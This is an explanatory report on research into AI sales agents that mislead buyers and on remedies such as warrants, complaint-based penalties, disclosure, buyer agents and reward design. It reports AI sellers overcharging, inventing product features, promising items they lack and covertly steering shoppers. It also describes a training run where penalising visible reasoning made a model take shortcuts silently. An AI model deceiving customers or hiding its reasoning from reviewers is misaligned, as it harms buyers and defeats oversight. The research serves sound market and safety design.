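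AI agents may follow incentives better when the rules are simpler. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies matching markets, in which participants report their preferences and a fixed procedure pairs them up. AI agents reported more truthfully under procedures that made honesty the best strategy, and the procedures worked as designed more consistently than they do with people. Some models still tried to manipulate the outcome.

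Over 16 rounds, the AI experts in the credence goods game cut their prices and most buyers entered the market. The table compares them with the students who played in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, in a version where experts competed, no rule applied and buyers could not recognise an expert from an earlier round.

| | Students | AI, no objective | AI, own payoff | AI, fairness | AI, combined payoff |
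|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who entered | 73% | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Average price paid | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Large problems undertreated | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Small treatments charged at the large price | 79% | 62% | 99% | 4% | 7% |
| Buyer's average points per round | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

In most versions of the game, AI buyers entered more often than the students, but not when selfish experts faced no rule. AI experts given no objective undertreated almost every buyer with a large problem, but their buyers did slightly better than the students because prices were lower.

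Allowing buyers to recognise experts reduced undertreatment by about 6 percentage points among experts with no objective, and by less than half a point among selfish ones. It raised the earnings of a group of four buyers over the whole game from 103 points to 184 when experts had no objective, but lowered them from 160 to 55 when experts were selfish. The buyers who earned 55 would have earned 102 by staying out, but they kept going back to experts who cheated them.

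A single sentence in the prompt about fairness or the combined payoff almost eliminated undertreatment. But experts who maximised the combined payoff lost nearly a point per round, and fair experts only broke even. The fair experts also gave the large treatment to about a quarter of buyers with small problems, which evened out the two players' payoffs by wasting money. When buyers could see the treatment, fair experts earned more than selfish ones (0.9 points per round compared with 0.5). This doesn't show that a fair expert would earn more than selfish rivals in the same market, because all the experts in a market had the same objective.

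### When buyers know the seller's objective

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) let sellers with different objectives compete for human buyers. The AI sellers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each game lasted one round.

Erlei first compared human experts with AI experts whose prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. With no rule, the AI experts always gave the small treatment and charged the price of the large one, while only 15% to 20% of the human experts overcharged. About 66% of buyers approached a human expert, compared with 44% to 50% for an AI expert. Under liability, about 78% of buyers approached the expert, whether human or AI.

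In one version, the AI also received 300 records of the prices earlier human experts had set and the choices buyers had made. When buyers could see the treatment, it then charged 4 and 8, which give equal margins. Buyers approached it as often as they approached human experts, but it undertreated them even though it gained nothing by doing so. Equal margins are a fairly good sign of honesty in people, but this AI had learned to set an honest expert's prices while still treating buyers dishonestly.

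Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the AI. Most did, and more did when they could choose its objective. A small majority of those who chose an objective picked fairness or the combined payoff over their own payoff. Only some buyers could see the chosen objective before deciding whom to approach.

| With no other rule | Objective hidden | Objective disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who approached any expert | 66% | 80% |
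| Buyers who chose a selfish AI | 53% | 11% |
| Buyers who chose an AI that maximised the combined payoff | 20% | 58% |
| Share of the maximum possible income achieved | 52% | 74% |

When the AI experts' objectives weren't disclosed, the market did no better than one in which every AI was selfish. Buyers often chose selfish experts because they charged less. Disclosure let the more generous experts compete on something other than price. It raised the market's income by roughly 20 percentage points, while liability raised it by about 35.

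The buyers could trust these disclosures because the researcher supplied them. A travel site could announce that its assistant "puts travellers first" while instructing it to increase bookings. Sites would have a reason to, since experts in the study earned the most when their AI was selfish and buyers didn't know. The human experts also chose their AI's objective without knowing that buyers might see it. If they had known, they might have picked whichever one sounded best. That wouldn't have hurt buyers in this experiment, because the AI received the same objective that buyers saw, but it would hurt them if sellers could disclose one objective and use another.

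### Ratings and warrants

A warrant is a deposit that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if the claim is shown to be false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* compares markets that have only ratings with markets that also have warrants. It uses a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds.

A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying. If a seller had backed a false claim of good quality with an $8 warrant deposit, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit.

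| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good, without a warrant | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells a poor product as good, with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller's average profit from a misdescribed product with a warrant is

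6 − 8p

This is less than the $4 the seller earns from an honest sale of a good product whenever p is above one quarter. Buyers should challenge far more often than that, because a successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed an average of 45.8 of the 357 products sold in each run, or 13%. With both ratings and warrants, they misdescribed 14.0 of 462, or 3%. The sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled.

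The $8 deposit can't fully explain this improvement, because warrants were optional. Buyers bought everything on sale, so a seller could have kept lying without a warrant and lost nothing. The prompt described how warrants punish misleading claims, and that description may have encouraged GPT-4o to be honest. The simulation is also weak evidence of how well ratings work, since sellers never lost a sale over a bad rating.

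The researchers repeatedly asked sellers in the ratings-only market what they would do in the final round, and the sellers always chose to switch to poor products. When asked what they would do if they had many bad reviews, sellers chose to start again under a new identity 63% of the time. They actually did this about 11 times per run. Human sellers on eBay have used the same tactics. However, each question offered only two answers, and the final-round question stated that switching would maximise profit, so the wording may have encouraged the response. A warrant should deter lying even in a final round, because the seller loses the deposit immediately.

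The researchers then posted messages about financial pressure in a channel that the sellers could read.

| Message | Misdescribed sales per run, ratings only | With warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A large debt payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants made little difference after the message about a price war. The paper's explanation is that a price war reduces the profit from honest sales, but prices in the simulation were fixed, so only the message could have affected the sellers. The difference could also be chance, because there were only five runs per condition and results varied widely between them. Without warrants, the average number of misdescribed products ranged from 7.4 in one set of runs to 131.6 in another. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the figure of 14.0 is a poor guide to how often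 a current AI seller would lie.

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues ran an experiment with 250 human buyers and about 5,000 rounds of product sales, reported in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025). AI sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), by the same team, presents warrants as a remedy for misleading advertising in general.

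A travel site could easily stake $75 on the claim that a fare includes a suitcase, since anyone can check the fare conditions. To settle a warrant on "this is the best flight for you", someone would have to judge what the traveller wanted. If an AI seller never mentions the suitcase, it has made no claim for the traveller to challenge.

### A penalty based on complaints

Most marketplaces can't check every claim, but they can count complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty called CARP that needs no information about whether a claim is true. It lowers a seller's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

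c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − allowance)

and does nothing if the complaint rate is below the allowance. The marketplace chooses c, the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance protects honest sellers from customers who complain by mistake. λ makes the penalty heavier for highly rated sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often about each lie.

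In the simulations, λ was about 3.6 and the allowance was about 7.5%, so a seller with complaints from 5% of customers would lose nothing. If 17.5% complained, the seller would be 10 points over the allowance, and the penalty would be 1.6 times as heavy at a perfect rating as at a rating of 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tested CARP on four older models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini, acting as merchants and writing listings for products from real catalogues. Telling the models to be honest often failed when they had to compete. They invented between 43% and 93% of the features they added to listings, depending on the model, the wording and the kind of competition.

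CARP reduced dishonest merchants' sales without reducing those of honest merchants. Under a flat penalty with no allowance, honest merchants kept only 91% of their sales. Such penalties can protect buyers even if dishonest merchants don't change their behavior, because fewer people buy from them.

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote, and they kept inventing features as their ratings and sales fell. They improved only after the researchers began adding a note to the prompt when a rating dropped, telling the merchant to reconsider why it might have lost sales. When the note stayed in the prompt, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A neutral note of the same length, added at the same times, had almost no effect. Explaining the penalty in every round also had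 much less effect than the note about lost sales.

In the bargaining experiment by Zaman and colleagues, by contrast, most models stopped lying when a large penalty made lying unprofitable. A model could work out from the prompt how a lie would affect its score, whereas CARP's merchants had to realise that their own false claims had caused an earlier fall in sales. A model may therefore ignore a penalty that it would respond to if the link between the lie and the penalty were clearer.

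CARP works only if misled customers complain more often than satisfied ones, and Yang and colleagues report that its protection breaks down when the two rates are nearly the same. It might catch an AI seller that hides the suitcase charge, because travellers discover it at the airport, but it would miss one that never mentions a better flight. The simulation also used a formula to generate complaints, and real customers may be less predictable.

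### Reading every conversation

A manager can listen to only a few of each salesperson's calls, but another AI model can read everything an AI seller writes, which makes rare problems much easier to find. If an AI seller falsely promises free luggage in one conversation in a thousand, a manager who reads 100 conversations will probably miss it, while a model that reads 100,000 would come across about 100 examples.

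False claims can also be faster to correct when the seller is an AI. A manager who catches one salesperson lying still has to find out whether the others do it. An AI seller's conversations all come from the same model, so an operator who finds a recurring false claim can change the prompt and test whether the new version still makes the claim.

But when false claims are rare, even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise more false alarms than it finds real cases. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a false claim. A reviewer that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest conversations would report 900 real cases and 990 false alarms. Those reports are good enough for choosing which conversations a person should check, but automatically fining the operator for each one would be unfair.

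Some deception isn't visible in a single conversation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace in which 100 AI agents bought and sold second-hand goods and rated each other. A seller could promise the same phone to two buyers in separate conversations, and each conversation would look fine to a reviewer who didn't know how many phones the seller had.

Wang and colleagues compared what the agents promised with records of what they owned. All five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to promise one item to several buyers under ordinary instructions, and did so more often when given sales targets and deadlines. In 15% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to, both sides confirmed the sale as complete even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. This rose to 33% when the prompt told the agents to exploit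 other traders. A reviewer who relied on the marketplace's list of completed sales would have counted all of these as successes.

Detecting omissions requires even more information. Suppose an AI seller accurately describes Fare A to the Lisbon traveller but never mentions Fare B. A reviewer with only the conversation can't tell that a nonstop flight was available for less than Fare A plus the suitcase charge. For a reviewer to find the omission, the operator would also have to store the list of fares the AI seller saw and the commission on each. An operator could hide omissions by deleting these lists, even if it kept the conversations.

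Reviewers can disagree even when they have complete records, as the AI graders in Maier and colleagues' flight experiment did about hidden sponsorship. A company could therefore make its AI seller appear far more honest by changing the reviewer.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply. A reviewer might find a sentence such as "Fare A pays more, so I won't mention the suitcase", which would be much clearer evidence than the reply. But if a developer uses such sentences to punish the model, it may stop writing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

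Although Google's model wasn't selling anything, the same could happen if a travel company penalised its AI seller for mentioning commission in its reasoning. The company's reports would show fewer suspicious thoughts, but travellers would get the same bad advice. Penalising misleading messages directly is more promising, as Wei and colleagues found with their AI prosecutors. But this works only for tactics the reviewer recognises, so an AI seller might still learn to palter (mislead with true statements).

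### Who pays the penalty

In TruthMarketTwin, a lost deposit immediately reduced the profit that the seller was prompted to maximise. A real AI seller may never receive information about a fine. If a regulator fines a travel site in June for what its assistant wrote in January, the assistant will behave the same way in July unless someone changes it.

Refunds could influence which version the company chooses if they arrived before the decision. In the earlier example, hiding the baggage charge brought in 300 extra bookings, worth $27,000 in commission. If the site had to refund $75 to each customer who hadn't expected the charge, 360 refunds, or about 11% of the 3,300 bookings made with the misleading version, would cancel out the gain. But if the company chooses a version after two weeks and most customers fly three months later, the refunds will come too late. They may also be paid from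 the customer service budget, in which case the people choosing the version might never see them.

A business fined for its AI agent's conduct may be unable to fix the cause. A shop that runs a ready-made agent can usually edit its instructions but can't retrain the model. If the model learned during sales training to hide charges, fining the shop will change the model only if shops switch to another supplier or make the developer share the cost. A developer that sells the same agent to thousands of shops could fix it for all of them at once, but it has less reason to if each shop pays for its own refunds.

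## Whether disclosure lets buyers protect themselves

A traveller who knows how much a site earns on each fare can take its advice less seriously or look elsewhere. Disclosure appeals to regulators because they can require it without banning commission or having someone read every conversation. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. Whether disclosure works depends on what buyers do with the information and how sellers respond.

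### How buyers learn to resist a sales pitch

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that earlier research had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. Through dealing with salespeople and advertisements, people form theories about what sellers want, which tactics they use, and how effective and fair those tactics are. They use this persuasion knowledge to cope with later attempts. For example, "only two seats left" is less persuasive to a buyer who has learned that some sites invent shortages. If buyers can do this, a regulator may only need to tell them what the seller wants.

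Persuasion knowledge helps buyers only if they suspect a motive. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that this suspicion depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention the buyer has to spare, according to *Persuasion and attitude change*, an online summary of marketing research. A travel assistant that asks friendly questions about a wedding may not remind anyone of commission. Disclosure can make travellers aware of the commission, but a traveller busy comparing luggage rules and connection times still has little attention left for the assistant's motives.

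### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jar closely and sent each estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For half of this second group, the estimator also saw a note in large type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

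The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
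| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It raised their suggestions by $4.00, but the average gap between their suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. Estimators therefore made larger errors with disclosure and seem to have earned less, although the drop in earnings was only borderline significant.

Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt less guilty because the estimators "had been warned". *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in later experiments. The guilt explanation fits Battigalli and colleagues' model, and it would mean that disclosure makes sellers feel less guilty about exaggerating.

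The coin experiment is flawed because most people underestimated how much was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right by accident, but the errors were larger because the guesses were more scattered.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a follow-up that avoided this problem. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses near their university, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 when they did not have to disclose this incentive and $255,000 when they did. They exaggerated even though they would advise the same estimators on all four houses. This time, estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly.

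People may discount biased advice too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggested answers strongly influenced the students, and warning them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference.

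Disclosure can also put social pressure on a buyer. Sah and colleagues (2013) found that disclosure often reduced trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. When a client knows that refusing would lose the adviser money, refusing can feel unkind or look like an accusation. This pressure should be weaker with an AI seller, because a traveller can close the chat without offending anyone.

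Not every experiment has found harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge the conflicting results and say that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A real adviser may believe the biased advice, as many of the Canadian financial advisers seem to have done.

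### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure on people shopping with an AI seller. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States, who each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. They randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to participants to be sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

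Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

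| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

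Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference on its own, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did, and this worked about equally well with all five models. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. Most people who failed to detect the steering therefore never suspected it, as Campbell and Kirmani's work would suggest.

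The warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, so disclosure may have helped a little. They tested the labelled chatbot in a separate experiment, a few weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book after an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some books.

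The chatbot that hid its intent persuaded fewer people but was harder to detect. An operator that judges its AI seller only by sales would prefer the version that didn't hide its intent, but one worried about complaints might accept fewer sponsored sales if customers rarely noticed the steering.

The chatbots rarely lied. They praised nearly all the sponsored books in superlatives or emotional language, and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about other books. They were also much more likely to describe the other books flatly or with caveats. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to make the alternatives unappealing, though this is only a correlation. This pattern could help explain why the labels did so little, since shoppers can't tell from a label beside a sponsored book that the chatbot gave its rivals lukewarm descriptions.

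The human advisers in the coin experiment exaggerated more when they had to disclose their interest. The chatbots wrote almost the same way with the labels as without them, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. With the chatbots, disclosure failed mainly because buyers didn't discount the advice enough.

### Whether the steering did any harm

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences among the five groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had persuaded people to want the sponsored books, since people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar.

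The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen labels. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. If 35% had kept their books at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of them changed their minds.

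The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the others. The experiment measures steering, but not how much a bad product would have harmed buyers. A real operator promotes whatever pays it most, which may be a worse product, as Fare A is for the Lisbon traveller.

The stakes were also low. Most participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many probably didn't care much which book they got. People spending $900 of their own money may resist more. The researchers later couldn't deliver the e-books and paid participants the price of the book instead, but everyone had chosen expecting a book.

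### Disclosing the instructions

A fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a particular position. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

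Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. People who had seen the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, as persuasion knowledge would predict. Participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how many would have left immediately.

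A similar disclosure for the Lisbon traveller might read: "We earn $90 if you book Fare A and $30 if you book Fare B, and we told this assistant to recommend Fare A." The traveller would then know which recommendation to doubt and why. In Erlei's experiment, buyers avoided selfish AI experts when they could see the experts' objectives, which suggests that this kind of information can help.

The political result may not carry over fully to shopping. A person loses nothing by refusing to change their opinion of a policy, while a shopper still needs a flight or a book and may find even a biased assistant useful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices. Participants who saw the instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, so an operator has good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily. The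 researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since a false one could mislead people further.

### Disclosing that the seller is an AI

Many rules require companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI, which is different from disclosing who pays for the advice. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this. One good reason for the requirement, apart from sales, is that people who don't realise they are talking to a machine may share sensitive information inappropriately, as *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out.

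This kind of disclosure once greatly reduced sales. *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold in the same way.

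A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) report in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* that disclosure reduced responses by about 11% among 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from a Chinese freight platform. Answering a call about freight is different from buying something, so the two results don't prove that people have become more comfortable with chatbots.

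In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, so disclosure gave them almost no new information. When people don't already know, telling them that a chatbot is an AI may lead them to avoid it, but it doesn't help them judge its advice. The Lisbon traveller could know that the assistant is an AI without knowing that it earns three times as much on Fare A.

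### Instructions from the buyer

Buyers can also tell a seller's AI what to do. In the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message and left the operator's instruction to favour sponsors in place. The table shows the share of replies that recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

| What the customer asked for | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
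|---|---|---|
| No extra request | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Maier and colleagues describe the last prompt as a request for a table, but it also included an instruction to choose by price. Asking the model to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without a table, so most of the improvement may have come from giving the model a clear rule. Asking it to be independent was less reliable, and two of the models recommended the sponsored flight about as often as before.

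These requests worked when the model had only two flights to compare and knew both prices. An operator could leave the cheaper flight off the list, and the table would look neutral even though it was incomplete. Buyers also have to know what to ask for. Maier and colleagues doubt that comparison would help someone in financial distress whom an AI refers to a payday lender.

### Agents that work for the buyer

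A buyer's own AI agent could make such comparisons every time, without getting tired or feeling obliged to the seller. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a field experiment in which a tool that showed shoppers the full price eliminated most of the overpayment caused by fees added late in the purchase.

Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each contract added a charge of up to $12 unless the renter cancelled it before a deadline. Renters without assistants opened the small print on about 83% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals, so disclosure alone often failed to protect them. On-time cancellations rose to 93% with an assistant that gave advice and 97% with one that could cancel for them.

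Fewer than 1% of shoppers in the field data that Huang and Xiao cite opened a licence agreement, so an assistant might help real buyers partly by reading terms they would have skipped.

Sellers responded by raising their daily rates. Assistants that could cancel saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers did not adapt, but only $8.70 when they did. Part of that saving came from making sure users had a car and didn't have to take taxis. Renters without assistants did not clearly pay more. Sellers could also make cancellation harder. When they required a phone call, renters with assistants cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals.

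AI agents can also be easier to influence than the people they represent. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave language models a decision task designed for people and varied the default option, the suggestions and which information stood out. Cues that shifted people's choices slightly shifted the models' choices much more, for better and for worse. Some recent reasoning models behaved more like people, but not consistently. A travel site that wanted to sell Fare A to such an agent might only need to make it the default.

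Allouah and colleagues found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) that shopping agents respond differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements from the platform. A platform that sells endorsements could exploit this. Wadi and Ma tested eight models in a simulated shop. According to Nordqvist's *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (2026), the models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking at product details had a cost. A buyer who asks an agent to "get a good deal" may therefore get less protection than one who specifies how to compare products.

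Agents differ greatly in how well they recognise fraud. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, but Claude Opus never did. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI tools have been accidentally sending shoppers to fraudulent shops.

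A buyer's agent also needs an operator that doesn't profit from steering the buyer. An assistant that earns affiliate fees has the same conflict of interest as the travel site it is supposed to check. Buyers could avoid this by paying for the agent themselves, and some seem willing to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees' Claude agents traded real belongings in 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants said they would pay for a similar service. But even an agent without this conflict can compare only the offers it can access, and some companies block outside agents.

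## Which design choices reduce misleading selling

An operator can try to make its AI seller more honest by changing how it earns money, what information the model receives, what training rewards and what the agent may show a customer. Regulators and marketplaces can add audits and legal duties. Researchers have tested some of these choices on real customers and others only on people acting as advisers or in simulations, so the evidence varies a lot.

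### Changing the operator's pay

Paying the same commission on every product removes the gain from steering, so b, the commission at stake, falls to zero. The commissions have to be equal in dollars, because a 10% rate would pay $50 on a $500 flight and $120 on a $1,200 one, which rewards selling the more expensive flight.

A travel site can't make every airline pay the same commission, but it can credit each booking with the same amount, say $60, when it trains a model on sales or compares versions of its AI seller. The staff who choose a version would then have no reason to prefer one that sells more of Fare A. But the site would still gain by selling the traveller a ticket, even if neither flight arrived in time for the wedding.

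A flat fee also removes that incentive if the traveller pays it whether or not they book. But many people refuse to pay a visible fee for advice, as British advisers found after the commission ban. Airlines could pay the flat fee instead, perhaps $1,000 a month to appear in the results. However, an airline that gets few bookings will stop paying, so this arrangement isn't fully neutral.

Operators could also repay the commission when a customer cancels, much as the firm in Inderst and Ottaviani's model withholds pay after a complaint. In the earlier example, the version that mentioned the baggage charge brought in 3,000 bookings and the version that hid it brought in 3,300. Suppose customers cancel 4% of the bookings from the honest version, so the site keeps its commission on 2,880. The misleading version still earns more unless customers cancel over 12.7% of its bookings. Most travellers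 discover the charge at the airport, when it is too late to cancel, so operators should also repay the commission after a successful complaint.

The model doesn't receive any of the commission. Most models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment barely responded to the commission rate. The cheaper flight never paid commission, so the experiment can't show what equal commissions would do. Equalising commissions would probably change little if the site left an instruction to favour certain airlines in the prompt.

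### Keeping the commission from the model

An operator could prevent the commission b from directly influencing a recommendation by withholding it from the model that chooses the fare. That model would receive the traveller's needs and every available fare, without sponsors or commission rates, and record a choice. A second model would then write the reply without being able to change that choice. The operator would still earn b.

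The best evidence for withholding commission information comes from human advisers, who gave less biased advice when they learned about their commission only after judging the products. Nobody seems to have tested yet whether the same approach improves an AI seller's recommendations. Encouragingly, models in KnownLieBench almost never lied to customers when the prompt gave them no conflicting incentive, but that test covered refunds and similar requests, not product choice. Researchers could test the effect on product choice directly and cheaply by giving a model the same two fares with the commission rates hidden, shown and then swapped, and counting how often its choice changed.

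Hiding commission rates from only one part of the system may not be enough. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows that biased questions can steer a recommender that knows nothing about the sponsor, so the rates must also be hidden from the component that asks the questions. Even if a model never sees the rates, it can learn from sales training which airlines pay more commission. The operator can also leave cheap fares off the list.

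Advertisers may soon be able to influence a language model's replies without using the prompt, in which case reading the prompt would not reveal the sponsor to an investigator. A language model writes by scoring possible next words, or pieces of words, and *AdSteer* (2026) describes a system that changes these scores to work advertising into a reply. One component controls when the changes start and stop, and others adjust their strength for different product categories. The system outperformed other methods on an advertising benchmark in three kinds of application.

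The paper presents this as a way to pay for AI services without making answers worse, but a fluent, relevant answer can still lead someone to a worse purchase. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* makes a similar point about advertising systems that measure quality by how closely a sponsored answer resembles an unsponsored one. A promise that recommendations ignore commission should therefore cover everything that affects the reply, including changes made while the model is writing.

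### Rewarding sales that suit the buyer

Training that rewards only purchases treats a misled customer as a success. Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell* proposes a different objective for a merchant's agent:

maximise qualified progress − λ × misrepresented actions

subject to

- product fit ≥ a minimum
- supported claims ≥ a minimum
- harm to consumers ≤ a maximum

The objective rewards qualified progress and subtracts λ sales for each misrepresented action, which is an offer the agent can't carry out. A booking or sales lead counts as qualified progress only if the customer is suitable and the agent has authority to arrange it. Telling a customer that no plan meets their needs can therefore be the right answer. In the seller's trade-off, this objective lowers the reward for misleading someone and gives the model something like a moral cost, c.

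Tannenbaum has not tested the objective, but one case from his small test of sales instructions shows why it might help. A customer wanted an office and expected to outgrow it after six months. One office had a six-month lease, and the other had a 24-month lease with a lower monthly rent. The model acting as a sales representative recommended the 24-month lease and offered to lock it in, though it had no way to do so.

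Suppose 1,000 customers like this one enquire, and the operator has to choose between two pitches. These figures are invented, and λ is set at 0.5.

| | Pitch for the 24-month lease | Pitch for the six-month lease |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who sign | 200 | 150 |
| Customers whom the lease suits | 80 | 135 |
| Product fit | 40% | 90% |
| Offers the agent can't carry out | 40 | 10 |
| Score if every signature counts | 180 | 145 |
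| Score if only suitable leases count | 60 | 130 |

An operator that counted every signature would choose the 24-month pitch, even after the penalty for false offers. Counting only suitable leases would reverse that choice. A minimum fit of 80% would also rule out the 24-month pitch, however many more customers signed. The penalty alone would reverse the choice only if λ were above 1.67, because at lower values the extra sales outweigh the penalty.

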